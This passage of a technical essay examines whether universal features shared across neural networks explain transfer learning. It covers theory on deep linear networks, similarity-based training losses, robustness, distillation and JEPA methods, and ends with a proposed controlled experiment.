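The comparison also differs from the butterfly example because most of these DNA models learned by predicting parts of unlabeled sequences, whereas Yang and colleagues' argument concerns supervised pretraining. Testing whether pretraining omitted a feature would require comparing models with the same architecture.

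Later work supports the finding that pretraining often helps little in genomics. *DART-Eval* (2024) reports that simpler models trained from scratch matched or beat much larger fine-tuned ones on DNA that regulates genes. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) cites experiments in which randomly initialized models matched or beat pretrained genomic models on tasks such as predicting histone marks. But these results do not show that missing features are the cause. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) compares the frozen representations of 40 genomic models on 100 tasks and warns that claims that one model outperforms another often rest on incompatible tests.

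Training directly on the target task can also leave out useful structure. In self-pretraining, a transformer first learns to fill in hidden parts of the target task's own inputs, then trains on the labels. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) finds that training on labels alone often fails to produce useful attention patterns, while filling in hidden parts produces patterns that fine-tuning can build on. This gain cannot depend on features shared between datasets, because there is only one. Since direct training can miss useful structure, comparing a pretrained network with one trained directly on the target may not reveal everything the pretrained network is missing.

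### Whether the target lies in the learned feature space

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, give a mathematical account of when missing features matter. They study deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another:

f(x) = xᵀW₁W₂…W_L

The source task is to predict βₛ·x from a list x of d random numbers, and the target task is to predict βₜ·x. Both βₛ and βₜ are directions of length 1, separated by an angle θ, and the labels have noise with variance σ². Pretraining has unlimited data and starts from very small weights. Tahir and colleagues prove that the network's features then reduce to the single direction βₛ. If a linear probe uses this frozen feature to learn the target from n examples, its expected error is

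sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2)

The first term measures the part of the target outside the learned feature space, and no amount of target data can reduce it. With γ = n/d, a network trained from scratch has an expected error of

(1 − γ) + γσ²/(1 − γ) if γ < 1, and σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1

Fine-tuning lowers this error by (1 − γ)(2 cos θ − 1) when γ is below 1 and makes no difference when γ is above 1. It therefore helps only if θ is less than 60 degrees and there are fewer target examples than input dimensions. The table shows the errors for d = 500, σ² = 0.04 and θ = 30 degrees. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

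| Target examples | From scratch | Frozen feature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Even an incomplete feature helps a lot when there are only 250 examples. With 1,000, the other two networks can learn the missing part, but the frozen one can't. Fine-tuning also loses its advantage, much as ImageNet pretraining did in object detection when He and colleagues trained for longer.

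In the model, a feature can be universal without being useful. Every pretraining run learns the same feature, βₛ, so it is perfectly universal across runs, but its value for transfer depends on θ. At 90 degrees, the feature contains no information about the target. Even then, pretraining can appear to help. With 490 examples, training from scratch gives an error of 1.98 because the network fits the noise, while the frozen network has an error of about 1, which is no better than always predicting zero.

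The 2024 preprint also proves that the similarity of two datasets need not predict transfer. Suppose the target label is −10 times the source label, apart from noise. The same feature serves both tasks, and a probe only has to change one output weight. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is

‖f − g‖² / (2σ²) = 11² / 0.08 ≈ 1,500

where f and g are the source and target functions and f has length 1. Larger multiples make the datasets arbitrarily different without making transfer any harder. The theorem makes the same claim for another measure, the Dudley metric, but that part cannot be right as stated, because this metric never exceeds 2. In simulations, neither the Kullback–Leibler divergence nor a third measure, the Wasserstein distance, predicted transfer.

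The theorem covers only source and target tasks that have the same distribution of inputs and differ in their labels, so it does not apply to a change from everyday photographs to X-rays. It is compatible with Yosinski and colleagues' finding that features transfer less well between less similar tasks. Similar pictures may often require similar features, even though a measure of similarity cannot guarantee that they do.

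Unlike the networks people use, deep linear networks can represent only linear functions, and here each task depends on a single direction. Tahir and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They generated target labels with a network of 100 hidden units and removed some of those units to create the source task. The more units they removed, the more of the target the frozen features missed, and the fewer examples training from scratch needed to overtake transfer. The theory predicted this crossover fairly well when there were many examples. But applying it to a large pretrained network would require identifying that network's features, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

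### A universal core and broader pretraining

Supporters of the universality claim could reply that networks share a core of universal features and that each training run adds some of its own. The scores are consistent with this, since one ResNet-50 gets most of the way to the score of four combined, with 37.91% compared with 46.55% on iNaturalist and 90.57% compared with 93.09% on CIFAR-10. But these scores do not measure the shared core, because one network's result also depends on features the others lack. Two networks could each reach 38% with largely different features. Most dimensions in Chen and Bonner's networks were far from universal, although the shared ones may matter more.

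The gaps could also come from narrow pretraining or from freezing the features. Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned four ResNet-50s separately on iNaturalist and then joined them. The joined networks scored 68.4%, compared with 66.7% for one fine-tuned network of equal size. Fine-tuning thus cut their advantage from 9.2 points to 1.7, so the target data can apparently supply much of what pretraining left out. But when Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned the four as a single network, it scored only 64.5%, which they attribute to the same loss of features.

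Self-supervised pretraining also narrows the gap between joined networks and a single network. When the networks were pretrained on ImageNet without labels, a linear probe on iNaturalist scored 49.1% with five joined networks and 47.6% with a slightly smaller single network. When they were pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures, three joined networks scored 47.2% and a somewhat larger single network scored 46.9%. This supports the idea that broader pretraining leaves out fewer useful features, although the comparison is less clean because the three joined networks differed in size.

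More pretraining data did not supply every useful feature. The single 1.27-billion-weight network pretrained on a billion pictures did barely better on iNaturalist than four joined ResNet-50s with 94 million weights in total, which were trained on ImageNet alone. Only the ResNets were trained with labels, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of broader data.

The butterfly example suggests that more varied training targets might help more than additional pictures. If the network had a separate output for each region, it would have to learn both color and tail length to reach zero error in all four. Predicting the next word may work somewhat like this, because different passages require very different knowledge. Yang and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot remove the bottleneck, but they did not test any models trained on ordinary text.

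Broader pretraining would save the explanation claim only if broadly trained networks filled their gaps with the same features. Otherwise, part of foundation models' success would come from features that are useful but not universal. Mahner and colleagues' comparison gives little reason to expect broadly trained networks to learn the same features, since training on a much larger version of ImageNet did not make models more universal.

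## Training networks toward more universal features

Guth and Ménard suggest that designers could maximize the universality of a network's encoding instead of its performance. They regard trained networks as partial views of one universal encoding, and leave open how best to construct that encoding. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* likewise calls agreement with a shared representation a learning objective in its own right, but adds that the theory needed to pursue it is missing. If universal features explain transfer, deliberately making a network's features more universal should make it transfer better.

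### The proposal as an objective

Guth and Ménard give no formula, but a simple version would minimize

L(θ) = L_task(θ) − (λ/M) Σₘ S(θ, φₘ)

where θ is the new network's weights, φ₁ to φ_M are M independently trained networks, S is a similarity score such as CKA, and λ sets how much similarity counts. Replacing performance entirely, as they suggest, would mean dropping the task loss L_task.

Training networks together only to agree with each other does not ensure that their features are useful. Each network could learn to respond only to a photograph's average brightness. Their CKA would be 1, but none of them could tell a butterfly from a zebra. The networks could also agree by starting from the same weights and never changing them. Independent training does not guarantee useful agreement either, since Guth and Ménard's networks learned similar encodings from different sets of random labels.

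Holding the other networks fixed prevents them from collapsing together, but it gives little reward for rare features. Suppose nine of ten reference networks respond only to wing color and the tenth only to the spacing of veins, and the two features are uncorrelated. The new network's activity has variance p along color and q along vein spacing. Its average CKA with the ten references is

(0.9p + 0.1q) / √(p² + q²)

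This is highest, at 0.906, when p is nine times q. Dropping vein spacing still gives 0.900, while equal variances give only 0.707. The best solution keeps the rare feature, but a slight pressure toward fewer features would remove it. If the references can change too, the tenth network can switch to wing color, and all the scores rise to 1.

The same algebra applies to any fixed set of reference networks. Average CKA is highest when a network arranges inputs the way the references' features do after being scaled to equal size and concatenated. With enough units, maximizing similarity to fixed networks therefore means copying all their features, including those they do not share.

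### A similarity term in the loss

A limited search of preprints found no experiment that trains on this objective with independently trained networks and tests whether greater universality improves transfer. In May 2026, Mahner and colleagues still listed universality-based regularization as an open question. Other methods build shared structure into the network rather than the loss. Some freeze universal filters, while others adapt a model by changing its weights only along a small set of directions that many trained models have in common, as in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025).

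The closest loss function comes from research on brain recordings. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, trained a network to recognize which movement a person is imagining. Brain signals differ so much between people that such a network often fails on someone new. They therefore added a term that rewards similar features for different people:

L = L_task + λ(1 − CKA)

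The experiment used λ = 0, 1, 10 and 30, with three random seeds each, and always tested the network on a person it had not seen. As λ rose from 0 to 30, agreement between people on held-out data fell from 0.153 to 0.135, and accuracy fell from 24.8% to 23.6%, where guessing gives 20%. The term did raise CKA within training batches, so it had some effect. Results varied so much between seeds that these small declines may be noise, but there was no sign of a benefit. The experiment also compared one network's features for different people, which is a different problem from agreement between networks.

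A similarity score can also change without a matching change in the network's behavior. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes joining two trained networks with a small layer trained using a loss that penalizes CKA. The joined network remained highly accurate despite the low CKA. Anyone who trains for high CKA should therefore check the result with other measures.

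### Mildly robust networks

An adversarial example is an input with a small change designed to make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training makes a network robust by training it on the worst such changes up to a size ε:

minimize over θ the average of max L_task(x + δ, y; θ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In *Uncovering Universal Features* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argued that training a network to be slightly robust, with a small ε, makes its features more universal. They altered pictures so that a slightly robust network would classify them as a chosen wrong category. These pictures fooled other, ordinary networks much more often than pictures designed against a non-robust network did, even when one network was convolutional and the other a transformer. They attributed this to the slightly robust network relying on features that all the others also have. *Adversarial Perturbations Are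 Not So Weird* (2021) compared different values of ε on CIFAR-10 and found a dramatic benefit for attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer, but only a small one, peaking near ε = 1/16, for attacks that aim at any wrong answer.

These experiments transfer an attack, so they do not show that robust features help with a new task. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), a larger follow-up, cites four other papers that found robust networks to be good starting points for transfer learning.

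Later work weakens the evidence for a link between robustness and universality. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared networks of varying robustness, using CKA and three other similarity measures. For networks trained on the full ImageNet, representations became more similar as robustness increased. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on 100 ImageNet categories, only one of the four measures, the overlap of nearest neighbors, showed a significant trend.

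The networks' predictions on ordinary pictures agreed less as robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues traced much of this drop to the final classifiers. When they trained new linear classifiers on the frozen features of the most robust ImageNet networks, the predictions agreed more than before, so the features were more alike than the original predictions suggested.

This work measures similarity between networks but not transfer to new tasks. Even if robust networks turn out to be both more similar and better at transfer, one need not cause the other. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It also discourages features that a tiny change to an image can disrupt, and the more stable features that remain might transfer well simply because they are stable, whether or not other networks learn them.

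### One student with several teachers

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs or representations of another, the teacher. With several foundation models as teachers, the usual loss, as *RADIO1D* (2026) gives it, is

L = Σₜ λₜ Lₜ

where Lₜ measures how far the student is from teacher t, and λₜ is that teacher's weight. The student has shared layers and a small separate head for each teacher, which translates the shared representation into that teacher's. The teachers do not have to agree, because the shared layers can keep whatever any of the heads needs.

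*SigLino* (2025) gives scores for two popular teachers. DINOv3 learned from pictures alone and SigLIP2 from pictures with text. The test gives each picture the label of its nearest neighbors in the frozen representation:

| Teacher | ImageNet | Birds | Food | Textures | Aircraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 85.7% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 80.5% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 86.2% | 85.1% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

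The averages are nearly equal, but DINOv3 is 5 points better on bird species and SigLIP2 is almost 8 points better on aircraft. Using the better teacher for each collection would give an average of 89.2%. The two models do not share equally whatever produces these differences, so a student that kept only their common features would lose it.

Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, distilled both of these models and SAM3, which outlines objects, into students with 412 and 631 million weights. They report strong improvements over earlier versions on important downstream tasks at the same computational cost, and new abilities learned from SAM3. These students had an updated set of teachers, so the improvement may come from better teachers rather than from combining them.

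Medical researchers use the same method to preserve specialized knowledge. In *Med-RADIO* (2026), a general model supervises the student on every type of scan, while each specialist model supervises only its own type. *GRAFT* (2026) extends the approach so developers can add new teachers later.

Distillation trains the student to resemble its teachers, but this does not make the student's features universal. Judging by the teachers' scores, much of the benefit seems to come from their differences. Researchers could test this by training one student only on what the teachers share and another only on what distinguishes them.

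### Pulling one model toward another

A representation-alignment loss trains a model to make its internal activity more like another model's while it learns its own task. The best-known example is REPA, a method for training image generators. For each patch of an image, a small trained layer converts the generator's activity into a form that can be compared with a pretrained image encoder's. REPA adds the mismatch between the two to the generator's usual loss.

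*What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) found that encoders with higher ImageNet accuracy do not reliably make better targets. If imitating an encoder worked because of universality, the encoder with the best general-purpose features might be the best target. The quality of the generated pictures depended more on the encoder's spatial structure, meaning how its representations of different patches relate to one another, and changing the loss to emphasize this structure improved the results. *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local* (2026) separates the encoder's representation into a part that describes the whole picture and a part that varies within it, and finds that most of the gain comes from the second part. Georgiou and colleagues' medical image generators also did better when their representations were spatially well organized.

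These experiments give better causal evidence than most because they change one part of the target at a time. But they measure the quality of generated pictures, and their target is a single encoder. A generator could become more like that encoder without becoming more like other models.

Networks can also be trained to match human judgments. Mahner and colleagues examined nine vision models that other researchers had trained further on people's judgments of which objects are similar. Universality increased in eight of the nine, and so did the models' ability to predict human choices and the activity of a monkey's visual cortex. This is the clearest sign that training can deliberately raise universality. Mahner and colleagues therefore suggest universality as a training target, but they did not test whether the eight models also became better at learning new tasks.

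### Prescribing the shape of a representation

Self-supervised methods can work without a teacher. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network takes several views of the same thing, such as two crops of a photograph, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. It learns to predict one view's embedding from another's. It could do this perfectly by giving every picture the same embedding, so the loss must prevent this collapse.

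Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, prevent it by prescribing the overall distribution of the embeddings:

L = (1 − λ) · L_prediction + λ · SIGReg

SIGReg projects the embeddings onto many random directions and penalizes any difference between each projection and a standard bell curve. This pushes the embeddings toward an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun argue that this is the safest choice when the later tasks are unknown. If some directions have much less spread than others, a regularized linear probe will do worse on at least one task that depends on the low-spread directions.

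Across eight image datasets, the LeJEPA network averaged 79.5% accuracy with all the labels, compared with 78.5% for the older I-JEPA. With one labeled image per category, LeJEPA averaged 29.6% and I-JEPA 30.2%. The LeJEPA network had half as many weights and trained for a third as many epochs. However, an improved version of I-JEPA reached 80.7% with all the labels and 32.1% with one per category. LeJEPA therefore pretrained with less computation, without clearly improving transfer.

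Prescribing the shape of a network's feature distribution does not determine which features it learns. One network could use all its dimensions for color and another could use all of them for outlines. Both feature distributions could be perfect isotropic Gaussians, yet the CKA between the networks would be close to 0 if color and outline were unrelated.

The prescribed shape may not be the best one. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that SIGReg often fails to detect missing dimensions. It accepted 90% of batches of 256 embeddings that were optimized to pass its test while using only 32 of the 64 dimensions they should have filled. Das and Chaudhari then split the target into three rules, for an embedding's length, its direction, and the independence of the two. On 100 ImageNet categories, accuracy was 78.9% with LeJEPA's original rule,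 80.0% with all three new rules, and 81.0% without the independence rule, although dropping that rule made length and direction less independent.

Das and Chaudhari explain that ambiguous pictures, such as one of a half-hidden ferret, naturally get shorter embeddings, and that the independence rule works against this. Their final method, PolarReg, leaves out that rule. With the same mid-sized architecture and 100 epochs on ImageNet, PolarReg averaged 79.7% on seven other datasets, and LeJEPA averaged 76.2%. In a larger network the gain was only 1.4 points, and accuracy on flowers fell from 91.2% to 86.2%. Transfer improved on average after they relaxed the prescribed shape, but the experiment does not show whether the networks also became more alike.

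### Views that make networks agree

A year after introducing LeJEPA, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, asked when separately trained JEPAs should learn the same representation. Their answer depends on which inputs the networks treat as views of one thing. As in Huh and colleagues' idealized case, a network trained on photographs and one trained on captions can reach the same solution, provided both training sets pair up the same scenes in the same way. For every scene z,

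f_image(photograph of z) = Q · f_text(caption of z)

where Q is a rotation. The theorem assumes unlimited data, perfect training, inputs that fully identify their scene, and a solution that is unique apart from rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for a simpler constraint than SIGReg and assume it for SIGReg itself. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports that LeJEPA recovers the variables behind simulated data, up to a rotation, when those variables are Gaussian. But *Good Views Are Not Enough* (2026) constructs cases in which the Gaussian term makes a network encode variation that is irrelevant to the scene, even though this variation changes at random from one view to the next.

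To test the theory, Balestriero and LeCun trained text networks on five captions for each of 29,000 photographs. One network treated different captions of the same photograph as views. Another, with the same architecture and training texts, used as views fragments of a single caption, which also share its wording. The first shared 6.2% of its nearest neighbors with a separately trained image network, the second shared 4.7%, and an ordinary language model trained on the captions shared 4.2%. Chance would give 1%. With text from 940 million web images, a network with 109 million weights reached 18.4% agreement with DINOv2, compared with 15.4% for a language model with 72 billion weights. The choice of views can therefore increase similarity without a larger network or more data.

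Researchers can use this similarity to classify photographs. Once they know the rotation between an image network and a text network, they can match a photograph to the category name with the closest text embedding. With a rotation estimated without paired examples, the new text network ranked the right category in its top five for 64% of photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. The best published result with the language models that Balestriero and LeCun compared was 56%.

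Das and Chaudhari provide a control for the same idea. They trained one network on color pictures and another on depth maps, then trained a classifier on the first network's features to recognize 18 scenes. The classifier did poorly on the depth network's features. After they fitted a rotation on 8,192 unlabeled pairs, its accuracy reached 75.1%, close to the 79.3% of a classifier trained on depth features.

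When a classifier built for one network is reused on another, similarity between the networks causes its success, because the classifier can work only if their representations correspond. Ordinary transfer learning does not require this correspondence.

### Agreement and rare features

The theory behind these results also shows that networks can lose information needed for some tasks when their features agree. No caption determines the exact angle of a photograph, so an image network that matches a text network perfectly must discard that angle. Balestriero and LeCun point out that a robot acting through a camera needs to keep track of it.

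Which features to discard also depends on the networks chosen for comparison, because making a network more universal among one group of models can make it less universal among another. In an experiment with video, Balestriero and LeCun trained one image network on different frames of a clip and another on crops of a single frame. The network trained on frames agreed more with the best text network, sharing 6.7% of neighbors with it, compared with 5.9% for the network trained on crops. But it agreed less with DINOv2, at 13.2% compared with 14.4%, probably because DINOv2 had also learned from crops.

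Combining networks avoids this choice by keeping features that only some of them have, which is why Zhang and Bottou's joined networks did so much better on plant and animal species. It requires a larger model or an extra round of distillation. Agreement between networks on the source task reveals little about what a single network lacks. *Transferred Discrepancy* (2020) compares two networks trained from different starting weights on a five-category version of CIFAR-10. Their predictions on those five categories were very consistent, but when given new classifiers for all ten, they disagreed on 21% of the test pictures.

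But not all rare features are valuable. Mahner and colleagues asked people to label groups of pictures that strongly activated a dimension. People saw no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Some of the least universal dimensions may be noise, while others may matter for tasks that people rarely think about when looking at pictures of everyday objects.

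### An experiment that varies only universality

Adding a loss term that rewards similarity to reference networks could improve a student network's transfer even if the reference networks' features are not universal, because those networks carry information from their own training. A fair test of whether universality improves transfer would give every student the same amount of help and vary only how widely the helpful features recur across networks.

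1. Train 20 reference networks from different starting weights, each on its own set of everyday photographs. Set ten aside for measurement.
2. For each direction of activity in the other ten, measure how well the remaining nine predict it on new photographs. Choose a shared set of directions that most networks have and a specific set that few have. Match the two sets for size, variance and how well a linear probe on them performs the source task.
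3. Train three groups of students with the same architecture, source photographs and number of steps. Each student learns the source task and also predicts a set of directions: the shared set, the specific set, or the shared set with its values shuffled among the photographs.
4. Measure each student's similarity to the ten networks set aside, with a correction for chance. Then measure transfer.

The matching in step 2 is the hardest part because shared directions tend to separate broad categories. If researchers cannot find comparable specific directions, the experiment cannot distinguish universality from usefulness on the source task. The shuffled group shows how much of any gain comes from just having an extra task.

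The groups need equal source accuracy, because weight decay can raise it while hurting transfer. The title of *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) indicates that better loss functions can do the same. Researchers could adjust the weight of the extra task in pilot runs until the groups match, then train new students for the main comparison. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) gives some reason to think the groups can be matched. In its mathematical analysis, most of the best solutions to a task do not have aligned representations, so networks can do equally well while differing in universality.

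The target tasks should include classifying broad categories, distinguishing similar species and analyzing medical scans, each with both few and many labels. Linear probes would test the frozen features, and fine-tuning would test the more common way of using a pretrained network. Each task also needs a network trained from scratch for comparison. Before transfer, researchers should give each layer the same weight scale in every group, so that they don't mistake the benefit of better-scaled initial weights for better features.

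Suppose that, with 500 labeled butterflies, training from scratch gives 60% accuracy, the shuffled group reaches 74%, the specific group 77% and the shared group 80%. Learning shared rather than specific features would account for 3 of the shared group's 20-point gain over training from scratch. If the shared and specific groups tied, the number of other networks that had the features would not affect accuracy. If the specific group were more accurate on species and the shared group on broad categories, neither aim would be best for every task.

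With ten students per group and a standard deviation of one point between runs, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.45 points, so the experiment would usually detect a difference of 1.3 points. If the shared group did not score higher on similarity to the ten networks set aside, the training would not have changed universality, and the transfer results could not be used to test the claim.
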